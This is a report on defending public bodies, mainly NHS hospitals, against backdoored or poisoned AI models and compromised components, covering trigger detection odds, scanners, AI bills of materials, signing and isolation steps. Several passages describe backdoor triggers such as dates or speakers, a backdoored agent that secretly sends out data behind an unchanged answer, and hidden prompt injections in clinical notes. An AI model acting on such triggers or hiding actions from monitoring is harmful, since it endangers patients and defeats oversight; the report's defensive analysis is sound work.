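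The X-rays were only 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than real scans. The detector also needs both the weights and the full training set, so a developer could use it but a hospital almost certainly could not. According to *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025), scanners that instead try to reconstruct the trigger can mistake other disturbances that fool an image model for a planted trigger, and so raise false alarms on clean models.

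Hospitals sometimes train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of pooling their patients' data. *Secure yet fragile* tested what a compromised participant could do and reported attack success of up to 100% on one set of tissue images. The result depended on the images and on the training method, which the hospitals can choose. With one method, attack success was 0% on a set of organ scans.

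Clinical language models have had less testing. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes backdoor experiments on four models that use patient records to predict whether someone will die in hospital. In a separate analysis of a widely used type of language model, it found that a backdoored model focused abnormally on the trigger words only when they appeared in the input, so a tester who never supplied the trigger would miss this sign.

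### The odds that an acceptance test includes the trigger

Before accepting a service, a buyer usually runs a set of test cases and checks the results. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of cases, each test case lacks it with probability 1 − p, and N independent cases all lack it with probability (1 − p)^N. The test set therefore includes the trigger at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

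If the trigger occurs in 1 consultation in 100,000 and the hospital tests 10,000, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is about 9.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other frequencies and compares them with the 2.5 million appointments a year expected for the scribe in Leicester and Northamptonshire. The trigger frequencies are illustrative.

| Trigger occurs in | Chance that 10,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Times a year in real use |
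|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cases | Almost 100% | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 cases | 63% | 30,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 100,000 cases | 9.5% | 300,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 cases | 1% | 3 million | 2 or 3 |

A test can include the trigger without the checker noticing its effect. If the checker spots only half of the altered notes, the chance of detecting a trigger that occurs in 1 in 100,000 cases falls from 9.5% to about 5%.

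The formula also assumes that the trigger appears by chance. An attacker can choose a string that never occurs in normal speech, and then ordinary cases will not include it, however many are tested. This protects patients to some extent, because the attacker still has to get the string into a consultation or a record. A date is a worse trigger because the attacker does not have to insert it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a system date in 2026. Tests that used a 2025 date would never have set it off, and from the following January every case would have contained the trigger.

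Other triggers are harder to include in a test set. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) concerns backdoors that a particular speaker activates, and it cites earlier work where the trigger was a set of small strings scattered through a conversation. If someone built a speaker-activated backdoor into a scribe, a test with actors might never reveal it.

### Why most alarms would be false

Scanning a model doesn't require waiting for the trigger, but when few models are bad, most of the ones flagged can be false alarms. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is bad, and a scanner detects 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. These figures are illustrative too, since nobody knows how many models in circulation contain backdoors.

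If 100 out of 100,000 models have been tampered with, a scanner might flag 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8%, would have been tampered with, so a buyer who cancelled a contract after every flag would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

For half of the flagged models to be bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, and showing that a scanner is that accurate would require testing it on thousands of clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested theirs on 13 and it flagged none. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so their result doesn't rule out a fairly high false alarm rate.

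With the same figures, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has been tampered with from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, at least for the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. An alarm is much stronger evidence if there was already a reason for suspicion. If a break-in at a supplier raises the chance of tampering to 1 in 10, an alarm then raises it to about 91%. A scan is therefore most worthwhile after a specific warning.

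### Testing a hosted model without the weights

The Leicester hospitals cannot run Microsoft's scanner on their scribe because they don't have the model files, but they could ask the vendor to run it. Some methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, but they are weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried one, ICLScan, on their backdoored models, and it found 4 of 12 in one family and 5 of 12 in another. It found these only because they had supplied the exact output that the backdoor would make the model produce.

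A hospital can still test the service's behaviour in the situations it cares about most. It could record a few hundred scripted consultations, write down what each note must contain, and run the recordings through the service at intervals and after every update. If it keeps the scripts private, a vendor cannot tune the product to them. Language models often word the same answer differently each time, so the hospital should compare facts such as doses and allergies rather than exact text. The Australian guidance adds that the reference data needs protection, because tampering with the reference answers would make the comparison worthless.

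The choice of test cases matters more than their number. A tester can search for triggers deliberately by taking one consultation and changing a single detail at a time, such as the date, the clinician, the hospital's name or the brand of a drug. If the note changes in a way the detail does not explain, somebody should investigate. A few hundred such pairs would cover a useful range of plausible triggers, but they would not reveal a trigger that nobody thought to test.

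Buyers can also run the same recordings through a second supplier's product and compare the outputs. The two products are unlikely to share a backdoor unless they use the same underlying model, which is possible when several vendors rent models from the same few companies. Most differences will be ordinary mistakes, so someone has to read them.

A buyer with direct access to the language model could also test how easily it can be made to break its rules. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their poisoned models had become broadly easy to jailbreak, and they consider this a useful sign of poisoning even when nobody finds the trigger. But careless training can have the same effect, so a model that is easy to jailbreak has not necessarily been poisoned.

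These results apply to the version the vendor was running on the day of the test. Without the model file, the hospital cannot confirm that the vendor is still running the same model a week later.

### What monitoring in use adds

The trigger in the earlier example, which appears in 1 in 100,000 consultations, would come up about once every two weeks in Leicester and Northamptonshire. Just over six weeks of real use would provide the 300,000 cases needed for a 95% chance of including it. Monitoring therefore covers far more cases than any acceptance test a buyer could afford, but some of the harm happens before anyone notices.

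Clinicians already read each draft note, so their corrections can provide evidence with little extra work if the product records them. A sudden rise in corrections after an update would show that something had changed, though not whether the cause was tampering or a bad update. A rare trigger would not noticeably change the average correction rate. To detect one, the hospital needs to keep a record of each serious error and look for something the errors share, such as one clinic or one drug.

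Monitoring has to cover a system's actions as well as its answers. In *SilentCall*, a backdoored agent (a model that can use other programs) gives the user the same visible answer whether or not the trigger is present. When the trigger is present, the agent also makes a hidden request that sends data out, which a clinician could not detect by reading the answer on the screen.

A hospital can catch some of this with simple rules at its own end of the link. A scribe needs to write one note to the record of the patient in the room, but should rarely need to open another patient's record. The hospital can set an alert for when it does, without knowing the trigger or even that backdoors exist. But the vendor's computers also receive the recording and the transcript, and the hospital's logs will not show whether a compromised system there passes them on.

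### Trusted sources or independent testing

The Australian guidance recommends using models from reputable providers as a "simple yet effective" precaution that does not eliminate all risk. This advice seems sound for malicious files, since an official copy in a safe format costs nothing extra. A reputable developer also has the weights and the training data, so it can run checks like Tamang's that no customer can. Today's independent tests miss too much to replace the developer's checks.

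The argument for independent testing is that even a trustworthy supplier can unknowingly pass on a poisoned model. Developers commonly train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 documents. Trivy's users had chosen a well-known security tool and still got the malware through its official channel. Developers also have little commercial reason to look hard for backdoors in their own products, or to publish what they find.

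A matching hash or signature is enough to rule out a swap after release, but only a test of the model or its data could reveal poisoning during training. The tester would need access to the weights, and it makes little sense for every hospital to pay for its own test. One independent laboratory could examine a widely used model on behalf of all its public customers, if the developer agreed to give it access.

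A single hospital that buys a hosted scribe would probably do best to choose an established vendor, restrict what the scribe can reach, and monitor it. It should still run an acceptance test, mainly to catch ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than backdoors. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that read documents or act on their own, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. These instructions can misdirect a model whose weights nobody has altered. Restricting what the tool can reach limits the damage from both kinds of attack.

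## Finding out where an affected model or component is in use

When a public body learns that a component is compromised, it needs to know which of its services run the affected version, where they run it, and what those services can access. How quickly it can find out depends mostly on the records it made before the alert.

### One alert, with and without an inventory

A hospital trust that read NHS England's alert about the poisoned LiteLLM library on the afternoon of 25 March 2026 could search its own servers and laptops for the package, even without an inventory. The search might miss a copy inside a ready-made software image, or one that somebody had since upgraded.

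For bought services, the trust first has to work out which products contain AI, probably from contract lists, invoices and what department heads remember. Then it has to ask every vendor whether its product uses the affected model or component. Until the replies arrive, it has to choose between leaving every link to the patient record open and closing links that are probably safe.

With a good inventory, the trust could do this instead:

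1. Search the inventory for "litellm". This finds every service that contains the library, including those where another package brought it in.
2. Check the version and the date of each entry. An entry from 2 March that gives version 1.82.6 does not clear the service, because the vendor's pipeline may have downloaded 1.82.8 on 24 March.
3. Ask only those vendors whether any of their machines installed 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 on 24 March.
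4. Look up which records and networks each service can reach and which credentials it holds, so that staff can start rotating them before the vendors reply.

The inventory reduces the number of vendors to ask, but only the vendors' installation logs can confirm whether a malicious version was installed. Those versions were online for less than three hours, so a list that a vendor updates monthly would almost never show them.

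An inventory of bought products would have been less useful for finding Trivy, the compromised security scanner. Vendors run scanners while building a product and do not ship them with it, so a list of the product's contents would normally leave them out. The buyer has to ask the vendor about build tools separately.

### What an AI bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a piece of software, in a form that a program can search. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models and datasets, with their versions and origins. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. They hold much the same information under different names:

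| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 | Use after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | `name`, `version` | `name`, `packageVersion` | Compare with the version in the alert |
| Standard identifier | `purl`, `cpe` | `packageUrl`, `externalIdentifier` | Match automatically, even if people spell the name differently |
| Maker and supplier | `manufacturer`, `supplier` | `originatedBy`, `suppliedBy` | Know whom to ask |
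| Hash | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` | Check a file against the published one |
| Type of model and training | `modelCard.modelParameters` | `typeOfModel`, `informationAboutTraining` | Judge whether a reported attack could apply |
| Training data | A component of type `data` | A dataset entry, linked by `trainedOn` | Find models that learned from a poisoned dataset |
| Parent model | `pedigree` | `descendantOf` | Find adapted copies of a compromised model |
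| Required software | `dependencies` | `dependsOn` | Find libraries that other libraries brought in |

CycloneDX also has a section for outside services, where a vendor can list a hosted model, its address and the data sent to it.

Vendors may not fill in these fields consistently. GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for checking AIBOMs automatically, suggests two possible places in CycloneDX for details of how a model was created, in a mapping the developer calls a "first take". If vendors choose different places, a search of only one will miss some models.

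### The minimum contents that governments have agreed

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries, published a minimum list for AIBOMs with the European Commission. The list has 50 items in seven groups:

- The list itself (10 items): its author, version and time of last update, the author's digital signature, the format and tool used, the stage of development at which the author made the list, and how the components relate to each other.
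- The whole system (9): its name, producer, version, last update, components, intended use, inputs and outputs, how data moves between the parts, and how the system uses that data.
- Models (13): name, identifier, version, date, producer, description, hash and hash method, technical properties, inputs and outputs, training, licence, and links to further documents. The description includes any parent model.
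- Datasets (10): name, identifier, description, content, hash, origin, statistical properties, sensitivity, licence, and the software or other datasets behind it.
- Infrastructure (2): the software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list if one exists.
- Security (4): protective measures, certifications, the producer's security contact file, and a link to known vulnerabilities.
- Performance (2): security test results and operating figures such as uptime.

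The list to compare with an alert is one made after the build, because it can record the version that the pipeline actually installed. A list made from source code before the build might record only that the program needs LiteLLM, without an exact version.

The G7 list is voluntary. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis thinks it could still help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cyber security agency ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops.

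The AI items are meant to supplement an ordinary SBOM. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the minimum contents of an ordinary SBOM in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The update added each component's hash and licence, and an instruction for SBOM authors to mark unknown information explicitly. This is useful in an emergency, because a blank field could otherwise mean either that the vendor has no such component or that nobody checked.

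Neither list shows what a component can reach in a particular hospital. The producer writes the list, and usually has no reason to know which wards use the product or what permissions the local account has. The G7 group considered including how far a system can decide or act by itself, because this would help people judge the damage from a compromise. It left the item out, partly because countries may handle the matter through other rules. SPDX already has a field for it, `autonomyType`.

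### An invented entry for a clinical tool

The following entry is for an imaginary tool that turns a doctor's dictation into a discharge letter. All the names except LiteLLM are invented, and a real file would be much longer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | LetterDraft 4.1, Example Health Ltd |
| Model | letterdraft-model 2.3 |
| Parent model | OpenBase 8B, release of 14 January 2026 |
| Model hash | SHA-256: 9f2b…41c7 |
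| Fine-tuning data | 60,000 artificial discharge letters, made by Example Health |
| Library | LiteLLM 1.82.6 |
| Outside service | Example Speech, model "transcribe-2026-02"; hash unknown |
| List made | After the build, 2 March 2026, 09:14 UTC; signed by Example Health |
| *Added by the trust:* location | Two hospitals, 14 wards |
| *Added by the trust:* access | Reads patient details; writes letters to the record |
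| *Added by the trust:* credential | Service account "letterdraft-01" |
| *Added by the trust:* contacts | System owner; Example Health's emergency number |

A search for LiteLLM on 25 March would find this tool. The recorded version is safe, but the entry is three weeks old, so the trust would ask Example Health what it had installed since. The trust would also know which account to watch and that a thief using it could add letters to patients' records.

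Suppose the alert concerns OpenBase 8B and gives the hash of a tampered file. Searching for that hash would miss LetterDraft, because fine-tuning changed the weights and therefore the hash. Compressing a model to run faster also changes its hash. The trust would find the tool only through the parent model field. It would then have to establish whether the tampering survived the fine-tuning, which is often hard.

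### What signing a model proves

A model is usually a folder of files containing the weights, settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. Changing any of these can change what the model does, so a signing tool computes a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the folder can recompute the hashes and check the signature. If a file has changed or gone missing, the check fails. A pass proves that these are the files the publisher released, but not that the files were safe.

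Signing makes it much easier to find affected copies. If a publisher announces that one of its releases was bad, every organisation with signed copies can tell which release it has, even if someone renamed the folder.

An origin record, often called provenance, is a signed statement of how a file was produced, for example which pipeline, code and data were used. If investigators find that a training server was compromised for a week in May, the publisher can use these records to list the models the server produced that week. A compromised server could write false records, so a separate machine should create and sign the records.

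The G7 list has a field for the model's hash but none for the model's signature. However, the list's author is asked to sign the list itself. If the model's producer wrote the list, that signature gives nearly the same assurance as a signature on the model, because it covers the hash. If a reseller wrote the list, the signature proves only that the reseller recorded that hash.

### Hosted models

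A buyer can't hash weights it never receives, and sometimes its vendor can't either. The G7 group tells anyone compiling an AIBOM to write "unknown" for the hash of a file they cannot access. If Tandem Health rents its language model from Microsoft without receiving the weights, an accurate AIBOM for the Leicester scribe would list "unknown" as the hash of the model that writes the notes.

The buyer then has to rely on the version name. Model providers commonly offer fixed names, which often include a date, and moving names such as "latest", which point to whatever version the provider currently recommends. A moving name has the same weakness as the version labels that the Trivy attackers redirected. The buyer should ask for a fixed name, although the provider could still change the filters, the standing instructions or the way it compresses the weights without changing that name.

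Providers also retire fixed versions of their models to free up computers. The vendor then has to move to a new version by a certain date, and the hospital needs enough notice to repeat its tests. The hospital should also get notice of changes to the instructions and filters, since these can alter a clinical note as much as a new model can.

For each draft note, the scribe should record the time, the product version and the model name returned in the provider's reply. If the provider later announces that one version was compromised from 3 to 9 June, the hospital can find the notes that version wrote. Without such a log, it would have to treat every note from that week as suspect, or about 48,000 notes at 2.5 million appointments a year.

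Some services also switch to a backup model when the main one is busy or fails, as LiteLLM's gateway can. An inventory that lists only the main model would therefore be incomplete. A hospital should ask its vendor whether any of the hospital's requests went to the affected version between specific dates, including when that version was used as a backup.

A hospital that asks which model a vendor's product uses still has to take the vendor's word for it. If the hospital repeats its own scripted consultations, it may notice that something has changed, but it cannot identify the model this way. An outside auditor with access to the provider's computers could compare the running model's hash with a recorded one.

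### How well governments know what they use

In November 2026, a UK minister said in answer to written parliamentary question 44419 that the government did not centrally track which AI models its departments use. The minister said that departments had published 157 transparency records and that a central view was planned. For now, someone in central government who learns that a model is compromised has to ask each department whether it uses it.

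The transparency records are the closest thing to a public register of AI systems. A minister pointed to them in February when an MP asked whether the government kept such a register, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The records cover tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", so a program that staff use only for internal work may not need one, even if it holds valuable credentials.

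The number of records is growing. KBY Technologies' *58% of the UK Government's New AI Tools Use Large Language Models* (2026) counted 161 on 8 December. Of the 38 first published in 2026, 22 described tools that use large language models, compared with 29 of 100 in 2025. Some records name the model, which would help a search, but departments write the records to explain tools to the public, not to list every library and version.

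Individual departments can sometimes answer questions about the models they use. In UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the department told the MP Ben Spencer that it did not use any open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from a developer based in China. In UK Parliament's *China* (2026), the Foreign Office answered the same question more narrowly, saying that it did not make such generative models available to staff "on our cloud platforms". This leaves open whether a supplier uses one inside a product that the Foreign Office buys.

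Each department took eight days to reply. Parliamentary answers need drafting and approval, so this is poor evidence of how long a search takes. But eight days would be far too long in a real compromise, since the European Commission lost its data within six days.

The reply from Work and Pensions is broader, but it does not explain how the department checked its suppliers' products. In an earlier answer, also in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the department said suppliers must provide "relevant AI and security evidence" and that checks continue throughout the contract, but it did not mention component lists. Without a component list, a supplier could fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and sell it to a department that believes it uses no Chinese models.

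Buyers need to know what a compromised model has affected as well as where it runs. A freedom of information request reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) found that the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves staff to verify AI-generated information themselves. If one of its models were compromised, the ministry would have trouble listing the documents to recheck.

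US federal agencies list their uses of AI in a public inventory each year. The 2024 edition had more than 1,700 entries, compared with the UK's 157 records. Much of the difference comes from the size of the US government and its broader rules on what to include. The US inventory leaves out national security systems, and the Defense Department does not have to take part.

The US inventory is also organised by use. An entry may describe a tool that summarises medical records and name the agency that runs it, but it will not normally list the tool's libraries or the hash of its model. After an alert about LiteLLM, an official could use the inventory to draw up a list of offices to call, but not to find the affected services directly. The UK government would find it harder to draw up such a list.

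The UK's energy department has reported two documented compromises of AI models, a rare official acknowledgement that these happen in government. The count alone doesn't show which models were compromised, when or how. "Compromise" might mean altered weights, a stolen key or a breach at a hosting company, each of which needs a different response. Another department using the same models would need at least their names, the affected versions and the dates to check its own systems. The energy department could share these details privately if publishing them would help an attacker, but without a central record of who uses which model, it would not know which departments to tell.

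### Stale lists, trade secrets and help for attackers

Component lists go out of date. A vendor may release a new version every week, and someone has to keep the hospital's copy of the list current. Vendors can largely solve this by generating a new list automatically with every build. The buyer should keep the old lists too, because an alert often concerns what a service was running last month.

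Automatic lists can still be incomplete. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, argues that AI coding assistants routinely add code and dependencies that never appear in a traditional SBOM. A scan of the finished product should find most of these dependencies, but it will probably miss code fragments that an assistant copied without their name or version. This gap may well grow, since AI now writes a great deal of software.

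Vendors also worry about trade secrets, which is reasonable for training data because a detailed description of the data and training method could help a competitor. But after most alerts a hospital needs only names, versions, hashes and a contact, and a hash reveals practically nothing about how to build the model. The vendor could keep the dataset details private and promise to search them when an alert names a poisoned dataset. Relying on the vendor's search is worse for the buyer than having the dataset list, but much better than having neither the list nor a promise to search it.

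In the workshop survey by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% of the 18 respondents (probably five) said their organisations had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. A single health trust may still have little bargaining power, so it makes more sense for a national buyer to ask for the lists on behalf of many.

The third worry is that a list could help an attacker by showing which services run a library with a known flaw. The risk is real, but the attackers in March did not need a list. Organisations without lists were no safer, and they took longer to find out whether they were affected.

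A buyer can reduce the risk by restricting who can read the lists. The trust's own additions need the most protection, because they show which account can write to which records. The inventory should contain account names but never passwords or keys. The trust also needs a copy that it can open when its network is down, since an attack might make the main copy unavailable.

Even a complete list is of no use until someone checks it against an alert. Allan Friedman, who helped to pioneer SBOMs, made this point to Schleifer in *Software Transparency Is Changing* (2026), and the G7 group recommends connecting AIBOMs to security alerts and scanning tools. A trust can run a simple test by choosing a common library on an ordinary day and timing how long staff take to name every service that contains it, the person to call at each vendor and the credentials to rotate.

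## Cutting off a suspect system while services keep running

A hospital that finds a suspect component in one of its services usually has to act before anyone can confirm what happened. Isolating the component limits the damage but takes away a tool that people may need. The hospital has to decide how much to disconnect, in what order, and how to keep treating patients without it.

### Six steps and the reasons for their order

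For a system on the buyer's own machines, this order suits most cases in which nobody has seen data leaving:

1. Stop automatic updates. An update could bring in another malicious version or overwrite the one that investigators need. Staff should also turn off automatic restarts and failover (switching to a backup copy when the main one stops), because either could bring the suspect system back.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the system, including its memory. Some malware exists only in memory, which a shutdown erases. The copy should go on storage that the suspect system cannot write to.
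3. Cancel its credentials. A thief can use a stolen key from any computer, so disconnecting the hospital's machine does not help. Staff should cancel every credential the system could read, including any that the intruder has added, as happened at the European Commission.
4. Block outbound traffic. This stops malware from sending data out or fetching new instructions. It is safer to block everything and then allow a few necessary addresses, because attackers can easily change theirs.
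5. Withdraw the system's right to write to records or trigger actions. Cancelling its credentials does much of this, but a session that is already open may continue for hours, and some tools act under the clinician's own login.
6. Switch it off. This comes last because it erases the memory, and because a later restart can run the malware again, as with LiteLLM.

Saving evidence comes before cancelling credentials because an intruder whose credentials stop working may guess why and use any remaining access to delete the logs. But copying a large server can take hours, which is too long to leave stolen credentials working. Staff can save the memory and the most recent logs first, then cancel the credentials and copy the rest.

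The order changes if an attacker is stealing data at that moment. Blocking outbound traffic then comes first, followed by revoking credentials and then preserving evidence. Disconnecting the machine from the network is better than cutting its power, which would erase its memory. If the attacker is using a stolen key to download from a cloud account, cancelling the key comes first, because blocking the hospital's own traffic won't stop the download. If the system is changing prescriptions, removing its write access should come before anything else, because a wrong dose can hurt someone within minutes.

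### Who can carry out each step

The buyer can do all six things only if it runs the model itself. With a hosted model, it controls only its own end of the connection. If the AI is built into a medical device or a patient-record system, the vendor may be the only one who can disable it.

| Step | Buyer's own machines | Hosted model | Built into a device or record system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop updates | Buyer | Vendor has to freeze the version | Usually the vendor |
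| Save evidence | Buyer copies logs, memory and files | Buyer saves its own logs and the outputs; vendor saves the rest | Buyer exports the access log; vendor saves the rest |
| Cancel credentials | Buyer | Each side cancels its own | The AI may have no account of its own to cancel |
| Block outbound traffic | Buyer | Buyer can stop sending new data, but the vendor still holds the old | Possible, but may disable other functions |
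| Withdraw write access | Buyer | Buyer, in the record system | Only if the product has a separate setting |
| Switch off | Buyer | Buyer stops using it; vendor stops the model | Vendor, unless the buyer shuts down the whole product |

The hospital can close the Leicester scribe's link to the patient record within minutes. It then needs to ask Accurx to have Tandem Health and its suppliers preserve their logs. This is urgent because vendors may delete logs on a schedule, and the audio is already gone. The hospital should also save the draft notes it has received, since they may be the only evidence it controls.

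A feature inside the record system is harder to isolate. A hospital that buys its scribe from its record supplier may have no separate account to cancel or connection to block. If the supplier does not answer, the hospital's only options are to tell staff to stop using the feature or to shut down the whole record system. Shutting down the system is also dangerous. *Contingency Planning* (2025), a guide for hospitals on losing access to their electronic records, lists medication errors, unavailable images, delayed follow-up of tests and cancelled procedures among the documented hazards.

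A hospital can often unplug a scanner or similar device from the network and keep taking images, which staff read at the machine. But the maker may need the connection to disable the AI or send a fix, so it is worth calling the maker before disconnecting the device, unless data is leaking from it. The maker should also confirm that the device is safe to use offline.

### What has to be in place beforehand

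Most of these steps are quick only if someone has prepared for them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) covers much of the preparation in *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, its advisory guidelines for public bodies.

One of its worked examples is a department that builds a chatbot for the public and a second version for its caseworkers. The department puts each version, and the model that serves both, in its own security zone. An attacker who breaks into the public website then cannot reach the internal system, and the department can disconnect the website while caseworkers keep working. However, the separation would not help if the model were compromised, because both versions use it. To keep either version running, the department would need a second model ready. NCSC-IE asks bodies that use open-source models whether they have a plan to replace a compromised model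 quickly.

Minimum access means giving each system only the permissions its job requires. A compromised AI scribe that can write only one note to one patient's record can do less damage before staff isolate it. Minimum access also makes the scribe easier to isolate if it has its own account, because cancelling a shared account would stop every other tool that uses it.

When all requests to AI models pass through a single gateway, staff can use it to block a model, redirect requests to another, or see what data was sent outside the organisation. But the gateway can be compromised, as LiteLLM was in March, and shutting it down stops every AI service behind it. Buyers therefore still need a way to cut each connection without using the gateway, such as a firewall rule written and tested in advance.

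The off switch also needs testing. NCSC-IE asks whether public bodies have tested that they can safely deactivate a system, whether they regularly check their "kill switches", and whether trained staff have the technical access and authority to override the system. In a realistic test, the night-shift manager would cut the real connection at a quiet time while someone times it and records what else stops working. LiteLLM's delay in October, when it had to wake staff, is a good reason to run the test at night.

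The vendor has to take part in the planning as well, since it carries out half the steps for a hosted model. The Irish guidelines call for an agreed runbook, which is a set of written instructions for handling an incident together, with named contacts on both sides. NHS England's *Business Continuity and Disaster Recovery*, a set of requirements for software suppliers, requires the supplier to test its continuity plans at least once a year and lets the buyer ask to watch. A buyer that attends could ask the supplier to include a compromised model in the exercise, because the usual response to a failed server is to switch to an identical copy, and that copy would contain the same compromised model.

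### Keeping part of the service running

Partial isolation removes only some of a system's access. It can be a good compromise, but only if it removes the access that the suspected attack would use.

Read-only access lets a tool look at records without changing them. This protects the records if the model's output is wrong, but it doesn't prevent theft, because data can be stolen just by reading it. If the hospital is worried about stolen data, it should stop the tool from seeing anything new, even if the tool's output is accurate.

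Another option is to have a person check every output before anyone acts on it. For a scribe, this adds less than it seems to, because NHS England already tells users to review and approve everything the product writes. In the same guidance, it warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A tired clinician may well miss an allergy the scribe left out, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

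A useful check would have to be stricter than the normal one. The clinician could write down the drugs, doses and allergies before opening the draft, then compare the two. If this took two minutes a consultation, it would add about 1,600 hours a week across the roughly 48,000 weekly appointments expected in Leicester and Northamptonshire, about the working time of 43 full-time staff. It may therefore be better to restrict the scribe to a few clinics, or to write the notes without it.

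Hospitals can also keep an AI scribe but disconnect it from the patient record and have clinicians copy approved notes across by hand. This stops the tool from altering records directly, but it brings back the risk of pasting a note into the wrong patient's file, and the vendor's computers still receive every consultation. Hospitals can check before buying whether a product allows this. NHS England's list of questions for buyers includes whether the user has manual control over what the product writes into other systems.

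Partial isolation can be stricter when the model runs on the buyer's own machines. Staff can run it with no network connection and move its input and output by hand. Then even a badly compromised model cannot send anything out, and the remaining risk is a wrong answer. Moving data by hand is slow, so this method suits a small number of important cases.

### The fallback that clinical safety rules require

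In England, two NHS standards cover the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. The 2018 versions of both were still in force in December 2026. NHS England is reviewing them, and its *Clinical Risk Management* lists 11 September 2026 as the closing date of the consultation.

Under DCB0160, a hospital works out how a system could harm patients, records each hazard and its causes, and decides how to control it. A clinical safety officer oversees this work. NHS England's guidance on scribes lists system unavailability as a risk to consider, so a hospital that follows the guidance should have written down what clinicians do when the scribe is off.

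Concentric's *DCB0160 clinical safety case report*, a vendor's template for a tool that records patients' consent to treatment, gives an example of such an entry. The hazard is that the usual digital process is unavailable, one cause is that the vendor's cloud service is down, and the control is a paper consent form. For the connection that supplies patients' details, the template recommends running more than one connector so that another takes over automatically if one fails. This is sensible for an ordinary fault, but during isolation staff would have to disable every connector to prevent the automatic switch from restoring the connection.

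An isolation can also last much longer than a fault. NHS England suggests writing an uptime target such as 99.9% into a scribe contract, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. Clinicians can type their own notes for a few hours and catch up later, but after several days the hospital may need longer appointments or fewer of them. A plan should include how many patients each clinic can see without the tool and when managers will start postponing visits.

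The fallback also cannot depend on the system it replaces. If the scribe and the dictation software use the same hosted speech model, an attack on that model disables both. Staff still have to know the old way of working. A junior doctor who has always used a scribe may need practice before writing a full clinic's notes unaided.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes health bodies' current duty as to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent changes in the law would let future versions require compliance and extend to IT suppliers. Focus groups for the review identified AI governance as a critical gap. NHS organisations also have a separate legal duty to plan for disruption, which NHS England's business continuity toolkit traces to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and the Health and Care Act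 2022. A hospital without a fallback for an important AI tool would therefore have difficulty defending itself, even if nobody had enforced DCB0160.

### The cost of losing Synnovis

The two best-documented recent losses of a UK public service are useful evidence of what happens when people suddenly have to work without a system, even though neither is known to have begun with a compromised AI component.

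Synnovis runs blood and other tests for hospitals and GP practices in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked it with ransomware, which blocks access to a victim's systems until the victim pays. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports that the attack delayed over 11,000 outpatient and elective procedure appointments, and that services were fully restored only by December 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* reports 1,710 delayed operations at two hospital trusts, which may be part of that total.

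The fallback during the Synnovis cyberattack had far less capacity than the service it replaced. According to PublicTechnology's *Synnovis concludes probe into complex NHS cyberattack* (2025), Synnovis sent non-urgent tests to other laboratories, and the NHS appealed for donors with type O blood so that fewer checks were needed before transfusions. A long wait for a blood test result was among the causes of one patient's death. Digital Health News' *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* reported on the wider harm to patients.

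The attack cost Synnovis an estimated £32.7 million, more than seven times its 2023 profit of £4.3 million, according to company accounts reported in *Cyber attack cost Synnovis estimated £32.7m in 2024* (Digital Health News, 2025). Clover (2025), a Health Service Journal reporter, saw NHS papers that put the resulting shortfall in NHS finances for 2024–25 at £35.7 million. The two sums may overlap, so the combined cost was between £35.7 million and £68.4 million, excluding the harm to patients.

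### The shutdown at the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the UK's state pensions and most of its working-age benefits. It detected an attack on the evening of 26 November 2026. By the next morning it had taken some online services offline "as a precaution" (DWP, 2026), while regular payments continued.

About 8.4 million people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could not reach their online accounts, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reported that the service came back after six days, but that pensions and personal independence payment, a disability benefit, were still offline on 2 December. The next day, Peters (2026) wrote in *Universal Credit is back online,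 but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access might still be intermittent.

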